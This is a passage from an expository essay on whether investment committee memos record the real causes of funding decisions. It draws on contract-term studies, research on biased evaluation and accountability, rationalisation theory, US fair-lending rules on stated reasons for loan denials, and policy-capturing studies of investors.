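- **Contingent pay.** Founders sometimes receive part of their shares only if the company meets a target, such as a level of sales or a patent. For each extra internal risk in the memo, the share of the founder's stake that depended on targets was about seven percentage points higher. For each extra external risk it was three or four points higher.
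- **Staged funding.** A fund can hold back part of its money until the company reaches agreed milestones. Each extra internal risk went with eight to twelve percentage points more of the money being held back. External risks had no clear relation to milestones, but each one went with a gap of about two months less before the next funding round.
- **Vesting over time.** When memos cited execution risks, more of the founder's shares tended to depend on staying with the company. That makes sense if the venture relies heavily on the founder's skills.

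Some terms didn't fit the pattern. The founder's total share of the company wasn't significantly related to any group of risks, and some of the fund's rights to get its money back weren't significantly related to internal risks.

These links are evidence that at least some of the risk sections recorded real concerns, because funds have to bargain for contract terms. Founders don't like giving up control of the board, and a fund that insists on it may lose the deal to a competitor. A sponsor who writes "incomplete management team" only because the template has a risk heading has no reason to bargain over it, so if every risk section were filler, the risks listed shouldn't predict the contract terms.

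The data mostly count against the alternative explanation that cautious firms both list many risks and negotiate tough terms, without any particular risk affecting any particular term. Longer memos did cite more risks, but the main results stayed the same when Kaplan and Strömberg accounted for length, and mostly held when they accounted for differences between firms. Different risks also went with different terms, which general caution would not explain.

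There is also a little evidence about the reasons to invest. The funds gave higher valuations to companies whose memos listed more strengths relative to risks.

### What the contracts leave open

All 67 memos concern deals that went ahead. Sponsors praised management in 60% of them, but they may have praised management just as often in deals that their firms turned down. If so, management quality didn't distinguish the companies that got money from those that didn't. Testing this would require memos on rejected deals.

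Choosing the contract terms is also a separate decision from choosing to invest. A worry about the chief executive can explain why a fund wanted control of the board without having affected whether it invested. Kaplan and Strömberg's results are therefore much stronger evidence that a memo's risk section explains how the fund structured the deal than that its section on the company's merits explains why the fund invested.

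The sponsor may also have shaped both the memo and the contract. Some of the memos list contract terms among the attractions of the deal, such as investing the money over time. In one, the sponsor notes that the management team is incomplete and that hiring a head of sales is a milestone for further funding. These sponsors evidently knew at least some of the terms when they wrote. A partner who always asks for board control could agree on it with the founder first and then find doubts about management to justify it. Allowing for differences between firms doesn't rule this out, because partners at the same firm can have different habits.

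Real doubts about management probably led to both the sentence and the board seat in many deals, but Kaplan and Strömberg's data can't confirm this because they don't record which came first.

The sample was also not random. The firms were successful ones that the researchers already knew. But six of the eleven provided information on all their investments from the period, which limits how far the firms could have picked their best memos.

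### Leaning before deciding

A sponsor who writes the memo before the vote can't be justifying a decision the committee hasn't made, but she may be justifying her own preference. People start to bend evidence towards the option they favour well before they decide.

Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, asked people to choose between two restaurants and to rate, one item at a time, which restaurant each new piece of information favoured. People read new information as favouring whichever restaurant they were already leaning towards. This happened both when the researchers had given them a preference beforehand and when they had started with none and developed a slight one along the way. The distortion was larger than the well-known kind that follows a decision, when people play up the merits of what they chose. A later study, *Predecisional distortion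 of product information*, found that it was roughly twice as large, and that it occurred even when participants hadn't been asked to choose.

An investment committee usually considers one deal, which it can accept or reject. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) tested this kind of decision in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*. They asked 118 students to imagine spending a $150 gift on a handheld computer, and gave them six descriptions of it, one per page. Half the students first read about its useful functions, and the other half first read its price, about $199. The researchers had checked in advance that four of the other descriptions were neutral.

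The students who began with the good news rated the neutral descriptions 6.06 on average on a nine-point scale, and those who began with the price rated them 4.86. Both groups read the same six pages, but 48% of the first group and 22% of the second chose to buy.

In a second experiment, 54 students assessed scholarship candidates and formed their own first impressions. When deciding whether to award the scholarship, those who leaned towards a candidate after one item rated the later items at 6.42 on average, against 5.10 for those who leaned against the candidate. This is weaker evidence, because a generous marker would favour the candidate at the start and also rate each later item highly.

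Suppose a venture capitalist makes a gut decision when she first meets a founder. She then phones a customer, who is polite about the product but not enthusiastic. That evening she writes down that the reference was solid, and her note goes into the memo. The note is prompt and sincere, and it refers to a real call. But a partner who disliked the founder might have made the same call and written that customers were lukewarm.

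The reference may still have influenced the partner's decision. Bond and colleagues traced the effect of the first page on the students' purchases to their biased ratings of the later pages, so the distorted evidence seems to have had some influence on what they bought. Likewise, the partner might have dropped the deal if the customer had complained. In that case, her memo would be right that the reference mattered, but it would leave out that her liking for the founder made the reference sound better than it was.

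*Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three experiments in which people who had not yet chosen looked for positive and negative information fairly evenly, then evaluated what they found in favour of the option they preferred. A memo can therefore list calls to both happy and unhappy customers and still be based on a one-sided reading of what they said.

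Warnings don't seem to be enough either. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo showed mock jurors a court video that told them not to form hasty opinions, and 75% of the students among them still distorted some evidence towards the verdict they were leaning to, according to Newswise. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* cites the same effect in professional salespeople, but also notes that its size varies a lot between studies. Distortion averaged only 0.43 points on a nine-point scale when people chose between two real wines. Investors probably have less room to distort a signed contract or an audited figure than an impression of a founder or a reference call.

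### Having to defend the memo

The case for trusting memos relied partly on colleagues who can challenge the sponsor. Whether that helps depends on when she has to answer to them and what she knows about them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to justify oneself reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In a later interview carried by Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability does so only when people respect their audience, don't know its views and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

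Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, showed how much it matters whether people write down their thoughts before or after stating a position. They asked 325 people to do both on four political issues, including capital punishment, with some writing first and others first marking their position on a scale. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to defend them to another participant. The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 means seeing only one side of an issue and 3 means recognising at least two.

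| When people wrote their thoughts | Anonymous | Answerable to someone whose views they didn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before taking a position | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| After taking a position | 1.64 | 1.39 |

Expecting to defend their views made people think in more complex ways if they wrote before taking a position, and in simpler ways if they had already taken one. All the scores were low, so even the best group was not especially thoughtful. But the commitment was only a few marks on a questionnaire, far less than a sponsor's weeks of work on a deal.

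Taking a position did not by itself make people's thoughts simpler, since the anonymous group scored about the same whether or not they had taken one. This is a point in favour of private decision journals, because someone who has already made up their mind may write a more balanced account if they don't have to defend their decision.

Other participants knew they would be talking to a liberal or a conservative. If they wrote down their thoughts first, they moved their stated positions towards that person's. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, they averaged 5.49 when expecting a liberal and 4.37 when expecting a conservative, compared with 4.80 when answers were anonymous. The shift was much smaller once the researchers accounted for the thoughts people had written down, which suggests that many had partly persuaded themselves of the new position.

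So a committee's tastes can affect a memo in two ways. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts points out that accountability can change what people say they think or how they actually think. A sponsor may mention recurring revenue only because her partners like it, or she may come to care about it while preparing to face them. It is her reason only in the second case, but the memo would read the same in both. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies, in a simulated meeting, to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

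Most sponsors write the full memo in poor conditions by these standards, because they know what their partners like and have already put their names to the deal. Conditions should be better for a short screening memo written before the sponsor has recommended anything, and for a memo to a red team whose members the sponsor doesn't know in advance. Both are inferences from experiments on other subjects, and a fund would have to test them.

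### What a timestamp proves

A timestamp on a copy of a memo locked before the vote proves that the text existed by then, so nothing in it can come from the investment's results, remarks made after the vote or later edits to the file. If the firm also logged who opened the copy, it can show that committee members had the memo's arguments available when they voted.

A memo written before the vote doesn't prove that the sponsor wrote the reasons down before she made up her mind, because there is usually no record of when she formed her preference.

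A series of dated drafts and notes can also show that a reason came too late to explain a decision. If Maria promised the founder on Monday that she would match the rival's offer, and first opened the turnover figures on Wednesday, turnover can't be why she made the promise, though the figures may still have kept her from withdrawing it. A reason that appears in the first draft could have affected the decision, but its early date doesn't show that it did. Maria could have written about turnover on the first day because every memo on a software company has a paragraph about it.

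## The view that a memo should be judged as an argument, whatever caused the decision

On a third view, a memo should be judged as an argument. The committee has to decide whether a company is worth the money, and for that it needs reasons its members can check, not an account of how the sponsor came to like the company. People who trust investment memos and people who distrust them both tend to judge a memo by whether it reports what led to the decision, which on this view is the wrong test.

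Mathematicians already judge proofs this way. A mathematician may guess from a few examples that a theorem is true and find the proof years later. Nobody rejects the proof because something else first convinced her.

By this standard, the best memo on Maria's dental software deal is the one based on the price, because any committee member can check the comparison in the annex. Her paragraph about customer turnover fails even if it is sincere. If she admitted that a rival's deadline had hurried her, the committee would learn something about her but very little about the company.

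### Reasoning as a way to persuade and to check

The psychological theory closest to this view is Mercier and Sperber's in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade each other and evaluate each other's arguments, and only secondarily to improve what people think on their own. Listeners risk being misled, so they consider how far they trust a speaker and whether a claim fits what they already believe. If they won't take a claim on trust, the speaker can show that it follows from premises they accept. This may persuade them, and it also gives them a way to catch a bad claim.

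Mercier and Sperber distinguish an inference, which is a mental process that ends in a belief, from an argument, which consists of premises and a conclusion. People are aware of the belief an inference produces but never of the process. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Mercier and Sperber say people often make the serious mistake of confusing the steps of an argument with the steps by which someone reached the conclusion. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" is a convincing argument that one exists, but people believed they existed before they heard it. A memo can likewise make a good case for a deal without describing how anyone reached the decision.

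If reasoning is for arguing, people should be one-sided when they make a case and much better at finding flaws in someone else's. Mercier and Sperber cite evidence of both. In early studies, people who had to defend their opinion on a question such as why children fail at school generally didn't anticipate counterarguments. But when researchers presented mock jurors with a different verdict from their own, nearly all could argue against it.

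Their most striking evidence is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% of people solve it alone, but 80% got it right in groups. Transcripts show that most of them changed their answer only once someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, so they weren't just deferring to the cleverest person in the group.

An investment committee can't expect the same improvement, because no member can show the others that a software company will be worth five times as much in seven years. With the card puzzle, anyone who sees the correct answer can show the others why it is correct.

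The members also need to disagree. When they already agree, Mercier and Sperber expect them to give each other more arguments for their shared opinion and become more convinced of it. Partners who all like recurring revenue could discuss Maria's memo and become more confident without learning anything.

A one-sided memo is therefore defensible under this theory only if somebody else argues the other side. If a fund has a red team or a stubborn partner, the sponsor can reasonably concentrate on the case for the deal, but otherwise the committee may never hear a proper case against it.

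### What an invented reason can contain

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that even a reason someone made up afterwards may contain useful information. He starts from the puzzle that people come to believe the stories they tell about why they acted. In one experiment he describes, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like Greece more. This looks like an error, because a choice they never made is no evidence about Greece.

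Cushman's explanation is that instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do. None of these works by weighing beliefs and desires, but evolution, experience and culture have shaped them to be useful. People's actions can therefore reflect information that their conscious reasoning lacks, and rationalisation extracts it in four steps:

1. A person acts from instinct, habit or a norm.
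2. She works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible.
3. She adopts them, although they played no part in the action.
4. She uses them later, in situations that the original habit or norm doesn't cover.

One of Cushman's examples is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for babies, but most mothers avoid them because of the taboo. A mother who concludes that she avoids the fish because it is dangerous is wrong about her motive, but she has recognized a real danger and may then decide not to feed the fish to her baby or to anyone who is ill. Cushman calls such a reason a "useful fiction".

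He also has to explain why people don't invent absurd reasons. Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain recoiling perfectly well. Cushman suggests that people do something close to Bayesian inference, in which

P(belief | action) is proportional to P(action | belief) × P(belief).

The first term on the right is how likely the action would be if the person held the belief, and the second is how plausible the belief was beforehand. "Snakes bite" and "snakes shoot crossbows" would make the action equally likely, but the crossbow belief had almost no plausibility beforehand.

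A fund partner who has met a thousand founders may feel uneasy about one of them without knowing why. When she has to explain herself, she writes that he couldn't name his three largest customers. That may not be what made her uneasy, but her colleagues can check it and a junior associate can ask the next founder the same question, so even a reason she came up with afterwards could improve the firm's later decisions.

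This works only if her unease was a good guide. Cushman accepts that if people acted only on sound reasons or outright errors, rationalisation would just spread the errors from their actions to their beliefs. Someone who habitually flips a light switch finds out at once whether it worked, but venture returns come too late and depend too much on luck to train a partner's instincts in the same way. A bank officer who has handled thousands of small loans has probably had better feedback.

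Replying to Cushman in the same journal, Altay and Mercier (2020) agree that rationalisation is a biological adaptation but say the data don't show that it leads to better decisions. They think it protects people's reputations and affects later behaviour because peers hold people accountable. This explanation fits the research on accountability better than Cushman's does. For example, a sponsor who justified one deal by its recurring revenue may feel bound to apply the same standard next month, even if it is a poor one.

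Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalising sometimes improves people's decisions by making their beliefs less accurate. They think its main benefit is making people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with. If they are right, a reason may help the person who gives it and still mislead a colleague who relies on it.

In another reply, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford disputes how strong the evidence is. The pension experiment partly supports this, since most people who missed a swap still described the fund they had actually picked. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly accept the phrase "useful fiction" but find it ambiguous, partly because Cushman leaves open whether beliefs and desires are fictions too.

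Cushman has shown how an invented reason could be informative, but nobody seems to have shown that investors' invented reasons are. The case for judging memos as arguments doesn't depend on such evidence, because the committee should check the claim about the founder's customers whether it came from a hunch, a habit or a spreadsheet.

### Stock clubs and admired companies

Asking for good arguments can change which investments people choose. Mercier and Sperber predict that reasoning pushes people towards decisions they can justify, even when those decisions aren't the best ones. The best evidence from investing is *Good Reasons Sell* (Barber, Heath and Odean, *Management Science*, 2003), which compared individual investors with stock clubs, small groups of friends, relatives or colleagues who pool their money. These clubs are like small amateur investment committees. At a typical meeting,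 a member proposes a share to buy or sell, and the others discuss it and vote.

The data came from a large American discount broker and covered 1991 to 1996, when 166 clubs made 3,499 share purchases and more than 66,000 individuals made about a million. Both groups were investing their own money, so they had no clients to answer to. A pension manager, by contrast, might pick an admired company only to have an excuse ready for clients.

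Barber and colleagues define a good reason as an argument that seems convincing by itself. They couldn't hear what the clubs discussed, so they used *Fortune* magazine's annual ranking of America's most admired companies as a stand-in for good reasons. Executives, outside directors and analysts rate the companies on eight qualities, including management, products and financial soundness, so people who favor a highly ranked company have plenty of arguments for it. MBA students in a survey found a high ranking harder to argue against than fast sales growth, a strong three-year return or any of the other measures.

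The researchers also ran an experiment with 48 MBA students to test whether working in a group causes the difference. Each student chose shares alone, then chose from a different set in a group of three. In every industry, they picked between a more admired company and a less admired one that was cheaper relative to its assets. The researchers disguised the companies' names.

| | Clubs or groups | Individuals |
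| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases of ranked companies that were in the most admired 10% | 46.5% | 33.0% |
| Purchases of ranked companies that were in the most admired 30% | 73% | 56% |
| Experiment: choices of the more admired company | 90% | 64% |
| Real investors' average yearly return before trading costs | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Real investors' average yearly return after trading costs | 14.1% | 16.4% |

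The clubs' preference for admired companies remained after Barber and colleagues controlled for company size, advertising, past returns and growth, so it wasn't only a preference for famous names. The clubs also weren't simply buying what most of their members already owned. The researchers formed 10,000 imaginary clubs of 15 individual investors, and no more than six members of any club held the same share.

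The good reasons didn't lead to better returns. Shares in large, admired, fast-growing companies performed poorly in those years, although many of the shortfalls were too small to distinguish from chance. Other investors had also noticed that these companies were good, so the share prices already reflected it. An index fund returned 17.8% a year after costs, more than the average club or individual.

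These results don't show that good reasons made the clubs do worse than individuals. The difference before costs wasn't statistically significant, and most of the difference after costs came from clubs making smaller trades and so paying proportionally more commission. The experiment also has weaknesses. The students had no money at stake, and they always chose alone first, so practice could have affected the group choices.

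Barber and colleagues call the clubs' choices "rhetorically safe", meaning that the shares were easier to defend in a meeting. The clubs' portfolios still carried about as much market risk as those of individuals.

A professional committee could easily have the same preference. A founder who used to run a division at a famous company is easy to praise in a memo, and few partners will argue against her. Private markets set prices less efficiently than the stock market, so an obvious strength may more often lead to a good investment in a private company. But rival funds can see the strength too, and they bid up the price.

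Suppose the committee approves this founder's company but would have refused it without the paragraph about her career. Her career then helped cause the decision, even if its main effect was to end the discussion. So a stated reason can affect the decision because it is persuasive, without being a good guide to returns.

A committee that judges memos as arguments therefore has to judge the whole argument. "The management is excellent" may be true and impossible to dispute, but it doesn't justify an investment if the price is too high. The memo also has to show why this company at this price is better than the other investments the fund could make.

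### When a lender refuses a loan

The most serious objection to judging memos only as arguments is that some people need to know what caused the decision. A fund trying to understand why it keeps turning down good companies will learn little from arguments that didn't affect its votes. Someone refused a loan needs the real reason even more, and American law entitles them to it.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination by lenders, covers loans to businesses as well as to consumers. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its principal reasons or notice of the right to receive them. Those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the lender cannot substitute a good reason that played no part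 in its decision.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must disclose a real reason even when the factor has no obvious connection to repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car. That is a weak argument for refusing credit, and a committee that wanted persuasive reasons would cut it, but the law requires the lender to include it because it was a reason for the refusal.

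A lender that uses a scoring system can calculate its reasons for rejecting an applicant. One method that the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 100.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
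| Income | 30 | 32 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 |
| Repayment history | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 90 | 102 |

The lender would name time in the job, where the applicant scored 15 points below average. An average score on that factor would have given her 105 points and she would have passed, so it was a cause of the rejection. An average score for income would have given her only 92. The accepted method doesn't require lenders to recalculate the total this way, but anyone with the scorecard can do it.

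When a loan officer decides by judgment instead of a scorecard, the stated reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. This requirement is sensible, since officers probably know what they have read. But an officer may have reviewed the applicant's debts and still be wrong, or lying, when she names them as the principal reason.

The regulation also rules out approximate reasons. Its sample refusal letters include a checklist, and under Appendix C, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in August 2026, lenders should not tick the closest item if it isn't the factor they used. A lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate.

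Suppose Daniel, who owns a bakery, applies for a loan. The bank refuses him because his business is less than two years old, but its letter says his debts are too high. They are fairly high, and a cautious lender could well refuse him for that. Daniel spends a year paying them down when he could have waited a few months or gone to a lender that accepts new businesses. If the bank had the wrong founding date on file, he would never find out about the mistake.

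A sound reason that isn't the real one can also hide discrimination. A loan officer might approve a man with the same debts as Daniel's and refuse a woman with those debts because she is a woman. Her letter cites the debts. The figure is correct and high debt is a good reason to refuse a loan, so a reader who judges the letter as an argument will find nothing wrong with it. Someone would discover the discrimination only by asking whether the debts made the difference and finding that the man was approved.

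### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB has recently weakened other protections around this rule. In May 2025 it withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including a 2022 circular on how lenders should give reasons when complex algorithms make the decision (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The consumer-law organisation NCLC (2025) points out that the withdrawals did not change statutes, regulations or official interpretations.

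In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The change took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page summarises this amendment and another from May, and lists no change to the rule on reasons for refusal. Two organisations sued over the April amendment on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for NCLC, which is representing them.

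These changes make the accuracy of stated reasons more important. Under the effects test, an investigator could challenge a practice by comparing its results for different groups, without proving why the lender had adopted it. Venable reports that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender's file is an obvious place to look, and a plausible false reason in the file helps conceal that evidence.

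The May amendment removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so outsiders will find it harder to notice if a bank cites high debt when it refuses one group of applicants but ignores it when it approves another.

A bank can still ask its officers for persuasive loan memos, but it can't safely copy the reasons from a memo into a refusal letter. If an analyst adds a ratio that the officer never looked at, the ratio may be correct and may improve the memo's argument, but a letter citing it would break the rule. The same would be true if the analyst were a language model trained to write good arguments.

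## Can investors say what moved them?

A bank with a scorecard can calculate why it refused an applicant, because it knows how many points each factor carried. A partner at a venture fund has no scorecard, but researchers can estimate from her decisions how much weight she gave each factor, then ask her how much she thinks each one counted. Psychologists call this policy capturing, and it is the most direct way to compare an investor's stated reasons with what drove her decisions.

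Most studies of venture capitalists have found that they describe their own decisions poorly, but a large 2025 study found that ordinary people choosing homes and films describe theirs fairly well. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Even the encouraging results come from conditions very unlike those in which a sponsor writes a memo.

### Estimating a scorecard from decisions

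Policy capturing usually goes like this:

1. The researcher picks some factors that might matter and writes descriptions of many companies, varying the factors independently. A strong team appears with a small market as often as with a large one.
2. The investor reads each description and decides whether to invest, or rates how likely she would be to do so.
3. The researcher fits a regression, an equation that predicts the investor's ratings from the factors. Each factor gets a weight, which measures how much the rating changes when that factor changes and the others stay the same.
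4. The investor reports how much weight she thinks she gave each factor, for example by scoring each one out of 100.
5. The researcher compares the two sets of weights.

Most of these studies use made-up companies because the first step is hard to do with real deals. Among a fund's real deals, the founders who went to a partner's old school may also be the ones his friends recommended. If the two always go together, a regression can't separate their effects. A venture fund also invests so rarely that its real decisions would include few approvals to analyze.

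Here is an invented example. Ben, a partner at Maria's fund, rates 64 made-up companies from 0 to 100. Each has a strong or weak team, a large or small market, and good or poor traction, meaning early sales or growth in users. The founder either went to Ben's old school or didn't. Ben's ratings fit this equation, in which each factor counts as 1 if the company has it and 0 if it doesn't:

rating = 30 + 15 × team + 10 × market + 5 × traction + 20 × school

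The four effects add up to 50 points, so the school's share is 20 out of 50, or 0.40. Ben then says how much he thinks each factor counted.

| Factor | Fitted weight | Stated weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Market | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Traction | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shared school with the founder | 0.40 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.98 over the first three factors, but about −0.25 once the fourth, schools, is included. If the researcher had left schools out of the descriptions, she would have found only the 0.98 and concluded that Ben's account was excellent.

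Anyone who takes the list of factors from a memo risks the same mistake, because the memo includes only what the sponsor thought worth mentioning. A test that varies only those factors can show whether the sponsor ranked them correctly, but it can't detect a factor he left out.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether the weights are the right size. Ben says the team made up half of his decision, but its actual share was 0.30. His correlation is still 0.98 because he put the three factors in the right order and got their relative spacing about right.

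The fitted weights describe a whole run of decisions, so working out what drove a particular one takes a further calculation. Suppose Ben backs every company he rates at 60 or more. A company with a strong team, a large market, poor traction and a founder from his school scores 75. It would have scored 55 if the founder had gone to another school, so the school helped drive Ben's decision. If traction had been good as well, the company would have scored 80 with the school and 60 without it, and Ben would have invested either way.

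### Stockbrokers and venture capitalists

Paul Slovic was among the first to try this kind of analysis on investors. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), he had two stockbrokers rate the growth prospects of shares using 11 factors from Standard & Poor's reports. Both brokers did a substantial amount of what he called configural processing, in which the importance of one factor depends on another. For instance, a broker might worry about debt only when a company's earnings are falling. A memo that lists debt and earnings as separate risks would leave out that rule.

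In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) recommended such methods for understanding how expert investors think. They called their own experiment "a methodological illustration" because their sample and the cases it judged were limited. The early work on brokers therefore shows how to measure an investor's weights, but it is weak evidence of how well brokers in general know them.

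The best-known test of whether venture capitalists know what drives their decisions is *A Lack of Insight* (Zacharakis and Meyer, 1998). Most earlier research had asked venture capitalists what they looked for, which assumes that they know. Zacharakis and Meyer instead had them make a series of decisions, used a regression to estimate how much weight each person gave each piece of information, and then asked how much weight they thought they had given it. The venture capitalists described their decisions poorly, even though the experiment gave them far less to consider than a real deal would.

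Investors' accounts of their decisions became less accurate as they received more information. Zacharakis and Meyer point out that most decision-makers want all the relevant information, so investors may understand their own decisions least under the conditions they prefer. A sponsor who has read a business plan, a consultant's report and a folder of due diligence knows a lot about the company but may struggle to say which information influenced the decision.

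However, the venture capitalists were very consistent in their decisions. Someone can apply a steady rule without being able to state it, and a regression can recover the rule. Zacharakis and Meyer saw this as a good basis for decision aids. It also fits the results from Bridgewater, where a model learned more from the experts' answers than other models did from the experts' instructions.

Zacharakis and Meyer add that people typically use three to seven factors in a decision and believe they use more. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports that people judging anything from a political candidate to a new food take in far less information than expected before they decide whether it is good or bad. If investors are similar, a memo that discusses a dozen factors probably includes several that had no effect on the sponsor's opinion.

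Dean Shepherd studied the same question in 1999. In a later article with Robert Mitchell, he cites that study and Zacharakis and Meyer's as evidence that venture capitalists struggle to articulate their investment decisions.

### Scoring the gap for 127 chief executives

The later article, *Capability Development and Decision Incongruence in Strategic Opportunity Pursuit* (Mitchell and Shepherd, 2012), shows in detail how researchers measure the gap between fitted and stated weights. Its participants were 127 people who ran technology companies, nearly all of them chief executives. They decided whether their own firms should pursue new business opportunities, which differs from a venture capitalist's job but also involves committing money under uncertainty.

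Each chief executive read 16 descriptions, covering eight opportunities twice each, and rated how likely they would be to invest. The opportunities differed in likely profit, how closely they matched what the executive already knew, how long they would stay open, and how many alternatives there were. Mitchell and Shepherd then asked the executives what they had considered, without giving them a list, and had them score the importance of each factor they mentioned from 0 to 100.

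To calculate the gap, Mitchell and Shepherd turned each set of weights into shares of its total and added up the differences. For Ben, the differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so his gap is 0.8. Without the school, it would be about 0.07. The chief executives' average gap was 0.75 the first time they did the task. By this measure, they described their decisions about as badly as Ben did, although every factor had been on the page in front of them.

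Mitchell and Shepherd's method probably makes the executives look worse at describing their decisions than they were. It treated a fitted weight as zero unless it was statistically significant, and it estimated seven effects per person from only eight different opportunities, so an executive could give a factor a small weight, report it correctly and still add to his gap. This might also explain why executives with more statistically significant factors had smaller gaps, even though Mitchell and Shepherd expected more complicated decision rules to be harder to describe.

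Executives with more experience founding companies and working in their industry had larger gaps. This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory that practice makes a mental process automatic and therefore harder to report. It also weakens the case for trusting a memo more because a veteran wrote it.

The study also tested whether writing down one's reasoning makes later accounts more accurate. After the first round, half of the executives drew a diagram of how the four factors had affected their decisions, with thicker arrows for stronger effects, and used it to talk through three more opportunities. The others drew a diagram of who in their company influences such decisions. Everyone then repeated the original task.

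Drawing the diagram of their reasoning had no clear overall effect on the executives. It helped most when they had a lot of experience as entrepreneurs but were younger, had less education or had worked for fewer years in total. Mitchell and Shepherd suggest that these people know things they have never had to explain. So asking a sponsor to set out her reasoning may help her understand it if she has rarely done so before, but there is little reason to expect it to help a partner who has written fifty memos.

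### Founders who think like the investor

The example of Ben's old school reflects a common worry about venture capital, that investors favour people like themselves and attribute the choice to merit. In *'I Like How You Think'*, Murnieks, Haynie and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of a less visible similarity, whether the founder makes decisions the same way as the investor.

Sixty American venture capitalists each judged 16 invented deals. The deals varied in the quality of the founder, the economics of the business and the founder's way of thinking. Some founders were planners, who researched the market and prepared for likely scenarios. Others were shapers, who started from what they had and built the business in small steps with people they knew. A questionnaire afterwards measured which approach each investor preferred.

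Investors gave higher ratings to founders who shared their approach. At least among investors who liked planning, they also gave more weight to a founder's quality when the founder was similar to them. A sponsor could therefore praise a founder's experience accurately in a memo without mentioning that it carried extra weight because the two of them think alike.

Murnieks and colleagues also asked the investors how important each factor was to them.

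| Factor | Fitted effect on ratings | Average stated importance, from 1 to 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the founder | 1.94 | 5.03 |
| Economics of the business | 0.88 | 5.31 |
| Similar way of thinking | 0.64 for each point of the investor's preference | 3.71 |

The investors rated the founder and the economics about equally important, but the founder had more than twice the effect on their decisions. They rated similarity lowest. Its effect depended on how strongly an investor preferred one approach, measured as the difference between two questionnaire scores on a five-point scale. For an investor whose scores differed by two points, the effect comes to about 1.28, larger than the effect of the economics. About a third of the investors had no significant preference, so similarity would have had little effect on their decisions.

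These figures are weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than they appear, because fitted weights depend on how the researcher describes the factors. The weaker businesses in this experiment still had significant growth potential and met the investor's minimum requirements. If they had been hopeless, the economics would have had a much larger effect. An investor who says economics matters most may be thinking of the hopeless businesses she turns down each month, and she could be right.

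Founder quality also combined start-up experience with how the founder met the investor. The better founder had managed a start-up and came recommended by a trusted associate, while the weaker one had never worked in a start-up and had met the investor at a networking event. Some investors may have responded mainly to the recommendation, but the regression can't separate its effect from that of experience.

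Similarity was also an open influence, unlike Ben's old school. Every description had a labelled paragraph about how the founder thinks, and an average importance of 3.71 out of 7 is far from a denial. Murnieks and colleagues acknowledge that some investors may have used the information only because it was there. In their interviews, one venture capitalist recalled a founder with "an approach to rigorous analysis much like my own". The investor turned down that founder's first venture but later did three deals with the same person. So at least one investor could easily name this influence, though it's unclear whether he or she would have put it in a memo.

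### A hundred choices between homes or films

The strongest evidence that people do know how they choose comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five studies involved 1,144 Americans, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of the kitchen and the traffic nearby. In another study, participants chose between real films, described by attributes such as plot and dialogue, and at the end had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that anyone would ask about it afterwards.

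After the last choice, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices. The table shows the average correlations.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, all nine attributes | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
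| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Paid observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |

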